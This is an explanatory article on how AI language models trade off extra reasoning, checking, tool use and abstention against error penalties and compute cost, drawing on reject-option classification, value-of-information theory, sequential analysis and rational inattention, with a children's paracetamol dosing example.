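# When Should an AI System Spend More Computation Before Answering or Abstaining?

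## What are the choices when an AI system gets a question?

The same AI model can answer a question within seconds or work on it for many minutes. It can also search the web first, or end without giving an answer. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right, how bad a mistake would be, and how much time and money the extra computation would take. Decision theorists studied choices of this kind long before language models existed. The choice is now common in AI because developers sell models with a setting for how much computation they use, and charge for that computation.

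### Tokens, traces and tools

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. A 200-token reply therefore takes 200 passes through the model, an example given in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. This makes the length of a model's output a fair measure of its test-time compute, which is the computation it uses on a question, as opposed to during training.

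A model can "think longer" by writing more before it commits to an answer. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate reasoning trace, a text that works through the task step by step, and warns against taking the word "reasoning" too literally. Developers train such models by rewarding final answers that pass a verifier, a program or model that checks whether an answer is correct. The verifier can be an algebra program for mathematics, or a compiler or a set of tests for code. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

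Users can influence that length through an effort setting. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though a given model may not offer all of them. Anthropic's run from "low" to "max", and Google has similar "thinking levels" for its Gemini models. The setting is another input that the model has learned to respond to. Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so a Claude model at low effort still thinks about a hard problem, but less than it would at higher effort. The setting also changes how many files a Claude model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it goes before it comes back to the user.

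A tool call is output that names a tool, such as a search engine, and specifies what it should do. Other software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads. Abstaining means ending without an answer, either by saying "I don't know" or by passing the question to a person or another system.

### One question, four ways to handle it

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how many millilitres of liquid paracetamol to give a two-year-old who weighs 12 kilograms.

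The system can immediately answer "7.5 millilitres". This takes only a few tokens, and the answer may well be right because the figure is common.

The system can think longer. In its reasoning trace, it might calculate a dose of 180 milligrams at 15 milligrams per kilogram, then convert that to 7.5 millilitres again, using a syrup with 120 milligrams in every 5 millilitres. With a longer trace, it might also note that manufacturers sell a syrup with 250 milligrams in 5 millilitres. From that bottle, 7.5 millilitres would contain 375 milligrams, about double the intended dose. More thinking can't determine which bottle the parent is holding, because the question doesn't include that information.

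The system can look for information that is in neither the model nor the prompt. It can use a tool call to fetch the product leaflet, or ask the parent which strength is on the label.

Or it can decline, and send the parent to a pharmacist.

A system can combine these options by thinking, searching, thinking again and still declining, but they suit different problems. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that may abstain, separates ambiguity from novelty. In ambiguity, the input does not determine the answer or the model has not captured the relationship between them. In novelty, the input is too unlike the training data. The unnamed bottle is a case of ambiguity. A drug that came on the market last month would be a case of novelty, and a model with no access to a leaflet could write a long reasoning trace without getting any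 closer to the dose.

All of this costs money. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for one of the strongest models on the market. At that price, a 300-token reply costs 1.2 cents. Adding 3,000 tokens of thinking raises the cost to 13.2 cents, because Anthropic bills thinking, tool calls and visible text at the same rate. OpenAI and Google also charge for thinking, although OpenAI's programming interface hides it and Google's returns at most a summary. OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists web searches at $10 per thousand, or one cent each, plus the cost of the tokens each search returns. Thinking and searching also delay the answer, which may matter more than the price to someone with a feverish child.

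### What the outcomes are worth

We can compare the four options by scoring them in points. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and an abstention earns 0. Each further step of thinking, checking or searching subtracts c points. If a right answer is worth a dollar to the user, the 3,000 tokens of thinking above, which cost 12 cents, subtract 0.12 points.

In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) score language models the same way, but without a penalty for computation. They name three cases: "exam odds", where a wrong answer has no penalty, "Jeopardy odds", where the penalty equals the reward for a right answer, and "high-stakes odds", where the penalty is 20 times that reward.

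Now take a system that can no longer think. It has an answer in hand and a confidence p, the probability that this answer is correct. Its expected score from answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining scores 0. Answering is better when p − L(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p(1 + L) > L, and so to

**p > L / (1 + L).**

The step cost c does not appear because whatever the system has already spent is the same for either option, so it cannot affect the last choice.

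| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer when p exceeds | Right answers needed to make up for one wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 9 |

With L = 0 any guess beats silence. At Jurayj and colleagues' high-stakes odds the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95, which is demanding but still short of the absolute certainty that they recommend for that case. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) runs the formula backwards, for use in tests: pick a threshold t, announce it in the question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. Its own formula gives 3.)

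The threshold depends on the situation, not the model. If a system is 80% sure of a trivia answer and the penalty for a wrong answer, L, is 1, its expected score from answering is 0.6 points, so it should answer. If it is 80% sure of a paracetamol dose and L is 9, its expected score is −1, so it should not answer. A single built-in level of caution therefore doesn't suit every question. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a penalty that stays fixed throughout training corresponds to one fixed threshold.

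The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it, which is now called the reject option. In the usual version, a mistake carries a penalty of 1, a correct classification carries none, and a rejection carries a penalty d somewhere in between. The system should then answer only when p exceeds 1 − d. This is the same threshold in different units. Compared with a right answer, an abstention loses 1 point and a mistake loses 1 + L, so d equals 1/(1 + L). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example d = 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.8 and matches L = 4. The same paper notes that once p is known to be above 0.8, whether it is above 0.88 or above 0.96 doesn't affect the decision. A more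 precise estimate of p is useful only if it might move p across the threshold, and the value of a further step of thinking depends on that possibility.

It can be hard to put a number on L, the penalty for a wrong answer, when the answer is something like a drug dose. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare Chow's version with two others that don't require a penalty for abstaining. In one, the designer caps the average loss among the questions answered, and the system answers as many as possible. In the other, the designer sets a minimum share of questions to answer, and the system keeps the loss on them as low as possible. They prove that in all three, the best strategy is to answer when the expected loss is below a threshold and abstain when it is above. Exactly at the threshold, the system may have to choose at random, with a set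 probability of answering. A hospital that can't put a number on L might still require a selective accuracy of 98%, meaning that 98% of the answers it receives are right. That requirement also implies a threshold.

The weaker point is p, because Chow's rule assumes that the confidence is a true probability. Hendrickx and colleagues caution that the rule is no longer appropriate when the scores are estimated from data, as they are in any real system. The rule needs calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a model reports 0.9 on questions it gets right 70% of the time, then with L = 3 it will answer them all, since 0.9 is above 0.75. It will lose 0.2 points per question on average, when abstaining would have lost none.

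### When declining leads somewhere

So far, abstaining has had a value of 0. For the parent it is usually worth more, since a pharmacist can answer instead. If v is the value of what happens after the system declines, answering is better when p − L(1 − p) > v. The threshold for p becomes (L + v)/(1 + L), which is higher when the fallback is more useful.

If the fallback is an expert who always answers, the formula takes a simpler form. Let the expert be right with probability q, face the same penalty for mistakes, and cost f points in fees and waiting. Then v = q − L(1 − q) − f, and the threshold works out at

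q − f / (1 + L).

If consulting an expert loses no points, the system should answer only when it is more likely to be right than the expert. If the expert is a pharmacist who is right 98% of the time, consulting them loses 0.2 points, and L = 9, the threshold for answering is 0.96, up from 0.9 without the pharmacist. The deduction has little effect here because the stakes are so high. The same deduction would bring the threshold down to 0.88 at L = 1 and 0.78 at L = 0.

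Declining to answer can also have negative value. At three in the morning, with no pharmacy open, an "I don't know" may leave the child in pain or the parent guessing. If declining loses half a point, v is −0.5, and with L = 9 the threshold for answering falls to 0.85. Jurayj and colleagues acknowledge such cases but set them aside, which designers of a medical chatbot could not do.

### Finding a better answer and checking the one in hand

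A system that can still think has a further option. Thinking can mean looking for a better answer or checking whether the current one is right, and the two are easy to confuse. In the paracetamol case, the system looks for a better answer when it works out the dose from the child's weight instead of recalling a typical figure. It checks its answer when it converts 7.5 millilitres back into milligrams or compares the result with the leaflet.

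A search for a better answer raises p on average. A check by itself doesn't change the average, but it raises p for answers that look safer after the check and lowers it for those that look wrong.

Suppose the system is 80% sure of its dose and L is 9. It should abstain, for 0 points. If more searching brings it to an answer with p = 0.88, it should still abstain, so the search gains nothing. Now suppose that it instead keeps its original dose and checks it with a test that passes every right answer and one wrong answer in ten. The dose passes 82% of the time, and a dose that has passed is right with probability 0.80/0.82, or about 0.98. If the system answers when the test passes and abstains when it fails, its expected score is 0.80 − 9 × 0.02 = 0.62, not counting the computation the check uses.

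With L = 0, the ranking reverses. The system would answer regardless of the check's result, so the check alone is worth nothing, while the search is worth 0.08. In practice, the two activities are connected, because a failed check is a good reason to search again.

There is some direct evidence that longer reasoning traces can both produce more correct answers and raise a model's confidence in them. Jurayj and colleagues gave 30 hard competition mathematics problems to two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B. They fixed the length of the traces at values between 500 and 8,000 tokens by cutting off longer traces and adding the word "Wait" to traces that would have ended early. They measured confidence as the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. With longer traces, the models solved more problems, and DeepSeek-R1-32B's average confidence in its correct answers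 rose even as the average came to include new correct answers. Thirty problems is a small sample, and both models are well behind current ones.

According to Anthropic, lowering the effort setting reduces both the time a model spends planning and exploring options and the time it spends re-reading and verifying its work. A user who lowers the setting to reduce exploration will usually lose some of the checking too, unless the prompt asks for it.

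## How much is one more step of thinking worth?

In the paracetamol example, a check earned points because a pass led the system to give an answer that it would otherwise have withheld. Ronald Howard built a general theory on this idea in 1966. The value of a piece of information is the difference between two expected scores:

value = (expected score if the system sees the result and then chooses) − (expected score of the best choice now).

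The expected gain from one more step, before subtracting the step cost c, can't be negative, because the system is free to ignore the result. The gain is zero when no possible result would change the system's choice. A step is worth taking only if its expected gain exceeds c.

Howard's theory covers information from outside, such as a laboratory test. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) applies it to "internal" information, which comes from thinking. J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good had each done this in 1968, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012). Good's aim was to control the search of a chess program. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later worked out the theory for whole sequences of computations.

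In standard probability theory, thinking can't tell a rational person anything, because they already know everything that follows from what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, they would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that any attempt to account for the effort of thinking would end in paradox. Hay and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning probabilities to the possible results of a computation that hasn't run yet, as one would for a laboratory test.

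*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) separates the value of a better result from the cost of getting it, with medical decisions as the main example. If a doctor is waiting, a rough answer now can be worth more than a complete analysis later. Many papers, including *Learning to select computations* (2017), use "value of computation" to mean the value after subtracting the cost. The figures below keep the two separate so that the same value can be compared with different costs.

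### A check at three levels of confidence

Suppose a check passes a right answer with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.2. The penalty L is 3, so the system should answer only when its confidence is above 0.75.

On 100 questions where the system's confidence is 0.6, it has 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and without the check it should abstain on all of them. The check passes 54 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. If the system gives those 62 answers, it earns 54 − 3 × 8 = 30 points, so the check is worth 0.30 points per question.

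At a confidence of 0.2, the check passes 18 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Giving all 34 answers would lose 30 points overall. The system should therefore abstain even when an answer passes, so the check is worth nothing at this confidence.

When its chance of being right is 0.95, a system without the check should answer. Over 100 questions, it scores 95 − 3 × 5 = 80 points on average. Adding the check stops 4 of the 5 wrong answers on average, which saves 12 points, but it also stops 9.5 right answers, which loses 9.5 points. The net gain is 2.5 points, or 0.025 per question.

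| Confidence before the check | After a pass | After a fail | Score without the check | Score with it | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.53, abstain | 0.03, abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.87, answer | 0.16, abstain | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.99, answer | 0.70, abstain | 0.80 | 0.825 | 0.025 |

The check has some value whenever p is between 0.4 and 0.96. Its value is 1.5p − 0.6 up to the answering threshold and 2.4 − 2.5p beyond it. The value peaks at 0.525 when p = 0.75, because answering and abstaining have the same expected score there and the result of the check determines which is better. If running the check deducts 0.12 points, as using 3,000 tokens did in the earlier example, it is worth running only when p is between about 0.48 and 0.91.

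Estimating the value of another step depends on calibration even more than the final choice to answer or abstain does. The overconfident system described earlier, which was right 70% of the time, lost 0.2 points per question by answering everything. With the check it would have earned 0.45 points per question, so the check was worth 0.65. But if such a system reports 95% confidence, it values the check at only 0.025 points. If running the check deducts 0.12 points, the system skips it and misses the evidence that it is overconfident.

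### Checking again

After one check, the system can run another, so it faces a stopping problem of a kind that statisticians solved in the 1940s. A lecture co-written by Chase Coleman traces this work to the Second World War, when Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis raised such a problem at a US government research group at Columbia University. Abraham Wald responded with sequential analysis, in which the statistician decides after each observation whether to stop or collect another.

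Wald's version was a test between two hypotheses. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied the general choice between taking a definite action and gathering more information, and gave explicit solutions for two actions with a constant cost per observation. The decision maker continues observing while their belief lies between two cut-offs, and stops and acts once it moves outside them.

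A system with one answer in hand has two such actions, since it can answer or abstain. Let V(p) be the expected score from confidence p onwards, if the system makes the best choice at every point. Then V(p) is the largest of three numbers:

- 0, for abstaining
- p − L(1 − p), for answering
- −c + P(pass) × V(p after a pass) + P(fail) × V(p after a fail), for checking again.

V appears on both sides, because the value of a check depends on what the system can do afterwards. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) scores the stopping of language models in much the same way, as correctness minus a price per token, though without a penalty for mistakes. Solving the equation numerically for the 0.9/0.2 check, with checks that err independently of each other, gives these cut-offs:

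| Step cost (c) | Penalty (L) | Abstain when p is below | Answer when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3 | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| 0.24 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| 0.12 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.98 |

A higher step cost moves the cut-offs closer together, so the system gives up sooner and needs less certainty to answer. A higher penalty raises both cut-offs. With L = 9, the system answers only when the chance of a mistake is about 2% or less, compared with 7% at L = 3.

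With the values in the first row and a starting confidence of 0.6, a failed first check lowers confidence to 0.16 and the system abstains. If the check passes, confidence rises to 0.87. A system with no more steps available would answer at any confidence above 0.75, but this one checks again because the expected gain is larger than the deduction for another check. If the second check passes, confidence rises to 0.97 and the system answers. If it fails, confidence drops to 0.46 and the system checks a third time. The expected score after deductions is 0.26, up from 0.18 with a single check.

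Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of steps under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. At p = 0.6, a perfect check would be worth 0.6 points, since the system would answer exactly when it was right. With c = 0.12, the average can't exceed five checks, though a single run with mixed results can last longer.

The results in the table depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. A model that rereads its own derivation may miss the same mistake each time, which would make a second pass weaker evidence than the first. The table therefore shows a best case for repeated checking.

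When the system has two rival answers, A and B, and one of them must be right, it can stop by answering A, answering B or abstaining. Suppose that each check points to the right answer 80% of the time, L is 3 and c is 0.3. The best policy is then to answer B when the probability of A is below 0.19, abstain when it is between 0.39 and 0.61, answer A when it is above 0.81, and check in the two gaps. Each way of stopping covers a single interval because of convexity, which Wald and Wolfowitz (1950) studied in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*. If abstaining is the best way to stop at two levels of belief, it is also the best at every level between them. When c is below 0.26, the system should never abstain, because it does better to keep checking until one answer is likely enough to give.

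In many experiments, people's slow decisions are less accurate than their quick ones. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, point out that a constant cut-off can't explain this, because if people always stopped at the same level of confidence, their slow decisions would be as accurate as their quick ones. The paper's explanation is that people don't know in advance how much the options differ. After a long run of inconclusive evidence, they conclude that the difference is probably small and that more thought would gain them little, so they settle for less confidence as time passes. A language model may likewise have less to gain from continuing when its checks keep disagreeing, since the disagreement is evidence that its checks are poor on that question.

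A deadline has the same narrowing effect in some models, though not all, even when the penalty per step is constant. According to *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026), Hammar and colleagues studied models that revise their own answers and derived a stopping threshold that doesn't depend on how many rounds remain.

Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that if the cost of time may vary freely from moment to moment, any stopping rule can be justified by some cost function. A convincing test of the theory therefore needs a cost set independently of the behaviour the theory is supposed to explain. For language models, token prices supply part of that cost.

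### Looking only one step ahead

A system can stop too early if it considers only whether one more step, taken alone, is worth the computation. This shortcut avoids the work of solving for V(p).

With the earlier 0.9/0.2 check, L = 3, confidence at 0.2 and c = 0.02, a single check is worth nothing because a pass only raises confidence to 0.53, which is too low to answer. A system that looks only one step ahead therefore abstains immediately. But two passes in a row would raise confidence to 0.84, which is enough to answer. Out of 1,000 such questions, 162 right answers and 32 wrong ones would pass twice, for a total of 162 − 96 = 66 points, or 0.066 per question. The system needs the second check only after a pass, which happens 34% of the time, so checking subtracts an average of 1.34 × 0.02, or about 0.027 points per question. Being willing to check twice therefore gains about 0.039 points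 per question over looking only one step ahead.

Hay and colleagues show that whenever the one-step rule favours another computation, the best policy does too, but the rule can stop when the best policy would continue. They also measured how much this early stopping worsens results in simulations with 25 options, where each computation was a noisy trial of one option. As the penalty for each computation shrank, the one-step rule soon stopped improving, because it reached a point at which no single trial could change its choice.

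The problem is likely to be worst at the start of a task. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, note that algorithms often have a set-up phase during which the result doesn't improve. Similarly, a rule that values each sentence of a reasoning trace separately would assign no value to opening sentences that define variables.

*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) shows that the one-step assumption fails in general, but a program that used it still played the board game Othello well. The program soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, so the advantage came from choosing which positions to examine.

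Hay and colleagues tried a less short-sighted rule in Go on a small board. Their program estimated an upper bound on the value of further simulated games, stopped when the bound fell below a set threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the usual method. The gain was smaller with very few or very many simulations per move. These are good results for the theory, but a game program can learn the value of a simulation by running thousands of nearly identical ones. The value of a language model's next paragraph is much harder to estimate in advance.

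### Deciding whether to think

Estimating the value of a step also takes computation, so the system may first have to work out whether the estimate is worth making. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (Lin, 2014) describes how each such question raises another one above it. In practice people do stop somewhere, and the philosophical problem is to explain why stopping there is rational.

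The objection is also practical, because a system that insisted on the perfect amount of thought could use up its whole budget finding it. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing deliberation steps optimally is NP-hard in several basic settings, even when evaluating each individual option is extremely simple. This means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, observe that deciding how to think is often harder than the original problem.

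Economists have worried about the regress because it seems to make their models incoherent. If people can't choose the best action, there seems to be no reason to assume that they choose the best procedure for choosing one. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that there is no inconsistency. If the regress continues without end, it yields a model of all the options as the person perceives them, including every way of refining those perceptions, and in that model the person does choose what seems best. This may resolve the theoretical problem, but it doesn't help engineers whose systems have limited time to respond.

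Russell and Subramanian have a more useful reply for engineers. They propose judging the program instead of each act of deliberation. A program is "bounded optimal" if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better over the range of situations it faces. Such a program may think too long about one question and too briefly about another. Its rule for how long to think doesn't need to be justified at each use, because the designer has already compared that rule with the alternatives. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) calls a related philosophical strategy "the way of indirection" and contrasts it with "the way of weakening", which relaxes the standards of rationality themselves.

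One way to build such a program is to compute the rule in advance. The cut-offs in the table above took many calculations to find, but a system that has stored them needs only to compare p with two numbers. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, went further and put the cost of the rule into the calculation. In one of their models, the value of a result after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), where k is the speed of progress, and each second costs c. The best time to stop is when the next second's improvement just equals its cost, which gives

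t = ln(k/c) / k.

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the system should think for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If the penalty for delay, c, doubles to 0.08, it should think for only 2.23 seconds, and the net value falls to 0.02. Working out the formula takes 0.01 seconds in the example, which loses 0.0004 points when c = 0.04. The regress ends there because another layer of analysis could not gain more points than it would lose to delay. The model's main weakness is that someone has to estimate k from similar problems. It also assumes steadily diminishing returns.

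People also seem to rely on signals that take little effort to compute. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed an approach called resource rationality, which explains mental habits as good uses of limited time and computing power. Evolution and experience can shape these habits, so people don't have to calculate them. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a model of memory in this tradition. In that model, people use the "feeling of knowing" they have before a name comes to mind to decide whether to keep trying to recall it. Without working out the exact odds, they can abandon a search that is unlikely to succeed.

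A learned rule can do the same job for a language model. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller that reads another model's reasoning trace and decides at paragraph breaks whether the model should continue, hurry or finish. On an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), average accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points and output became 53.3% shorter. But the training reward counts only the tokens that the reasoning model writes and ignores the controller's own computation, even though the controller has 4 billion parameters, more than half as many as the model it supervises.

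## What does the theory of rational inattention add?

The checks in the last section had fixed error rates, and the system could only choose how many to run. In practice, a system also chooses what to check. With the paracetamol dose, it could recheck the multiplication or consider which syrup the parent is likely to have. Confusing the two syrups doubles the dose, while a rounding error barely changes it, so the system should spend most of its effort on identifying the syrup.

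The economist Christopher Sims developed a theory of this choice, rational inattention, to explain why people react slowly to prices and other news they could easily look up. A central idea in *Rational inattention* (Sims, 2005) is that people choose the nature of their remaining uncertainty as well as its amount. In the most common version, the agent may learn anything it likes, with any pattern of errors, and loses κ points for each unit of uncertainty it expects to remove.

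### Measuring uncertainty with a coin

The theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693, which is also called one bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.325, and a coin with two heads has none.

Suppose someone looks at a fair coin and gives a report that is right 90% of the time. The report lowers the listener's entropy from 0.693 to 0.325, whichever side it names. The expected reduction, 0.368, is the mutual information between the coin and the report. At κ = 1, the theory deducts 0.368 points for this report and 0.693 points for a perfect one, which is the maximum for any report about a single fair coin.

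*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) gives a simple reason for using this measure. If an agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions, and each question reduces its payoff by the same amount, the total reduction is proportional to the expected number of questions, which entropy measures. Sims started from the limited capacity of a communication channel, such as a telephone line, to carry information. An agent with a fixed capacity loses no payoff by using it, but the limit has a similar effect because attention to one matter leaves less for the others. The two versions differ when the stakes change, because only the agent in the first version can think more about an important question.

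### Why choices follow a logit formula

Matějka and McKay prove that the best plan under this cost has a simple form. Let u(a, s) be the payoff of action a when the truth is s. Let P(a) be how often the agent takes action a overall, averaged over everything that might be true. The probability of taking action a when the truth is s is then

P(a | s) = P(a) e^(u(a, s)/κ) ÷ [the sum of P(b) e^(u(b, s)/κ) over all actions b].

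Economists call this a logit formula. They had long used a version without the weights P(a) to describe how people choose between, say, a bus and a train.

An agent needs information only to make its action depend on the truth. If it takes action a more often when s is true than it does overall, κ times the logarithm of the ratio P(a | s)/P(a) is subtracted from its payoff. Under the best plan, the result must be the same for every action the agent might take in a given situation, because otherwise it could gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. This makes the ratio proportional to e^(u/κ), which is the formula above. If two actions have the same payoff, the agent is more likely to choose the one it takes more often overall, because choosing it requires less information. As κ approaches zero, the agent always finds the best action, and when κ is very high, it ignores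 the truth and does whatever looked best beforehand.

Under rational inattention, adding a new option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Matějka and McKay describe an agent that can take a safe payoff of 1/2 or gamble on an action that pays 1 in one state and 0 in the other. If the gamble looks unpromising, the agent takes the safe payoff without thinking. Adding an option with a large gain in one state and an equally large loss in the other makes it worth finding out which state is true. The agent will then sometimes learn that the original gamble pays off, and choose it.

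### Think and answer, or don't think at all

Suppose a system has two equally likely answers, A and B, and one of them must be right. As before, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L, and abstaining earns 0. By symmetry, the system gives A and B equally often.

To find out whether it ever abstains, we can use a condition set out by Hansen, Miao and Xing (2025), in *Robust inattentive discrete choice*. Take the term e^(u/κ) for the option in question, divide it by the sum in the logit formula, and average over the possible truths. If the result is at most 1, the option has no place in the best plan. For a system that always answers, the sum is ½(e^(1/κ) + e^(−L/κ)) whether A or B is right. The term for abstaining is e^0, or 1. The system therefore thinks and then always answers if

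**e^(1/κ) + e^(−L/κ) > 2.**

If the left side is below 2, the system abstains without thinking. Mixing "think and answer" with "abstain at once" does no better, because the mixture's score lies between the scores of the two plans. A plan that includes abstaining after thinking is such a mixture, since the system would abstain at a belief of 50–50, which is where it started.

With L = 3, the results are:

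| Information cost (κ) | What the system does | Accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | thinks, then answers | 99.97% | 0.654 |
| 1 | thinks, then answers | 98.2% | 0.325 |
| 1.5 | thinks, then answers | 93.5% | 0.061 |
| 2 | abstains at once | – | 0 |

At κ = 1, an accuracy of 98.2% earns 0.928 points before costs. Getting there removes 0.603 units of entropy, which leaves 0.325 points.

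The system switches to abstaining at κ = 1.64, where its accuracy is still 92%. It never gives an answer it is only 80% sure of, even though 80% is above the 75% threshold for L = 3. That threshold applies to a system whose confidence is already fixed, whereas a system that can choose how confident to become either computes until it is well above the threshold or abstains without computing.

Only the ratio of payoffs to κ matters in these formulas. Doubling both the reward and the penalty has the same effect as halving κ. A system that abstained at κ = 2 would then think and reach 98.2% accuracy. The model and the question are the same in both cases, so low effort on unimportant questions doesn't show that a system is incapable of more effort.

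### Abstaining after some thought

The system may again abstain after thinking if it favours one answer from the start. If κ is 2 and L is 3, as before, but the system starts out 80% sure of A, answering at once would earn 0.2 points on average.

The best plan is to think a little, then either answer A or abstain. On average, the system answers 72% of such questions and abstains on the rest. It answers A 81% of the time when A is right and 37% of the time when A is wrong. Its answers are right 89.8% of the time, and when it abstains, its confidence in A has fallen to 54.5%. The plan earns 0.428 points before the deduction for thinking and 0.285 after it.

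The two stopping points, 54.5% and 89.8% confidence, are the same for any starting confidence between them, but a system that starts at 60% abstains more often than one that starts at 80%. A system answers at once if it starts above 89.8% and abstains at once if it starts between 50% and 54.5%. The stopping points therefore work like the cut-offs in the last section, except that they come from a penalty on information instead of a particular check with known error rates.

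Hansen and colleagues warn that the solution can be very sensitive to the starting belief, and propose a more cautious version for agents that don't fully trust their starting belief. The warning applies to poorly calibrated language models. In this example, a model that should start at 80% would abstain without thinking if it reported 50%, and would answer without thinking if it reported 95%.

### Other prices for information

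When thinking is penalized in proportion to how much it reduces entropy, removing the last doubts lowers the score very little. With κ = 1 and L = 9, the system would think until it was 99.995% sure, for a net score of 0.307. It would still answer if a mistake lost a million points, because becoming completely certain about a 50–50 question takes only 0.693 off the score. It is hard to believe that a system working out a drug dose could become certain so easily.

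In *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information*, Morris and Strack (2019) explain the source of the problem by comparing entropy with Wald's sequential sampling. They show that when there are two possible answers, an entropy penalty is equivalent to gathering evidence one small piece at a time, with a penalty on each piece proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current probability of one of the answers. At 98% confidence, the penalty per piece is only 8% of the penalty at 50%. Morris and Strack think a penalty that falls as confidence rises may suit the burden of mental processing, but find it less natural for physical information gathering.

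If each piece of evidence has the same price throughout, as in Wald's problem, the total is proportional to the expected change in the log-likelihood ratio, a measure of how strongly the evidence favours one answer. Starting from 50–50, the cost of reaching confidence p is proportional to

(2p − 1) × ln(p/(1 − p)).

This grows without limit as p approaches 1, so certainty is never worth reaching. The table below compares the two costs, scaled so that they are equal for the first small piece of evidence.

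| Penalty (L) | Entropy cost, κ = 1 | Constant price per piece of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | answers, 98.2% accurate, net 0.325 | answers, 91.8% accurate, net 0.167 |
| 9 | answers, 99.995% accurate, net 0.307 | abstains at once, net 0 |

At the higher penalty, the system answers nearly perfectly or not at all, depending on the formula. Anyone who uses the theory to set a policy for high-stakes questions needs to know which formula is more accurate.

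*The Cost of Information* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2019) derives the constant-price formula from general principles. It requires that two independent pieces of evidence cost the sum of their separate costs, and that a half chance of getting a piece of evidence cost half as much as getting it for certain. With some technical conditions, these requirements determine the cost except for one coefficient for each ordered pair of possible truths, which reflects how hard the two are to tell apart. If a company phones customers to learn about demand, 100 calls cost ten times as much as 10. The entropy cost doesn't add up this way. If two people independently report on a fair coin and each is right 80% of the time, the first report costs 0.193 at κ = 1 and the second only 0.126.

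Pomatto and colleagues see Sims's cost as the effort of reading a newspaper and theirs as the expense of producing one. For an AI system, thinking about a document already in the prompt is more like reading, and running an experiment is more like producing the newspaper. Sims also recognised the difference. A drug company's chief executive could order a clinical trial, commission a focus group or step outside to see whether it is raining. If each result is 50–50 in advance, each supplies one bit, so measuring them in bits doesn't help the executive choose between them.

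Entropy and the constant-price formula both belong to a wider family called posterior-separable costs, in which the cost of thinking is the expected rise in some convex function of the agent's beliefs. This function increases as beliefs move towards certainty. Morris and Strack prove that with two possible answers, every sufficiently smooth cost in the family matches a sampling problem in which the price of evidence may depend on the current belief. Hébert and Woodford (2023), in *Rational Inattention when Decisions Take Time*, similarly show that an agent who gathers evidence gradually can make the same choices, with the same probabilities, as one who picks a whole information plan at the start.

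Rational inattention and optimal stopping are therefore closely related. A stopping model describes each step the agent takes, while a rational inattention model describes only the agent's final beliefs. The match is looser when there are three or more possible answers. Morris and Strack show that a sampler with a fixed source of evidence then can't reach every pattern of final beliefs that a freely chosen information plan could.

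### Testing the theory without knowing the cost

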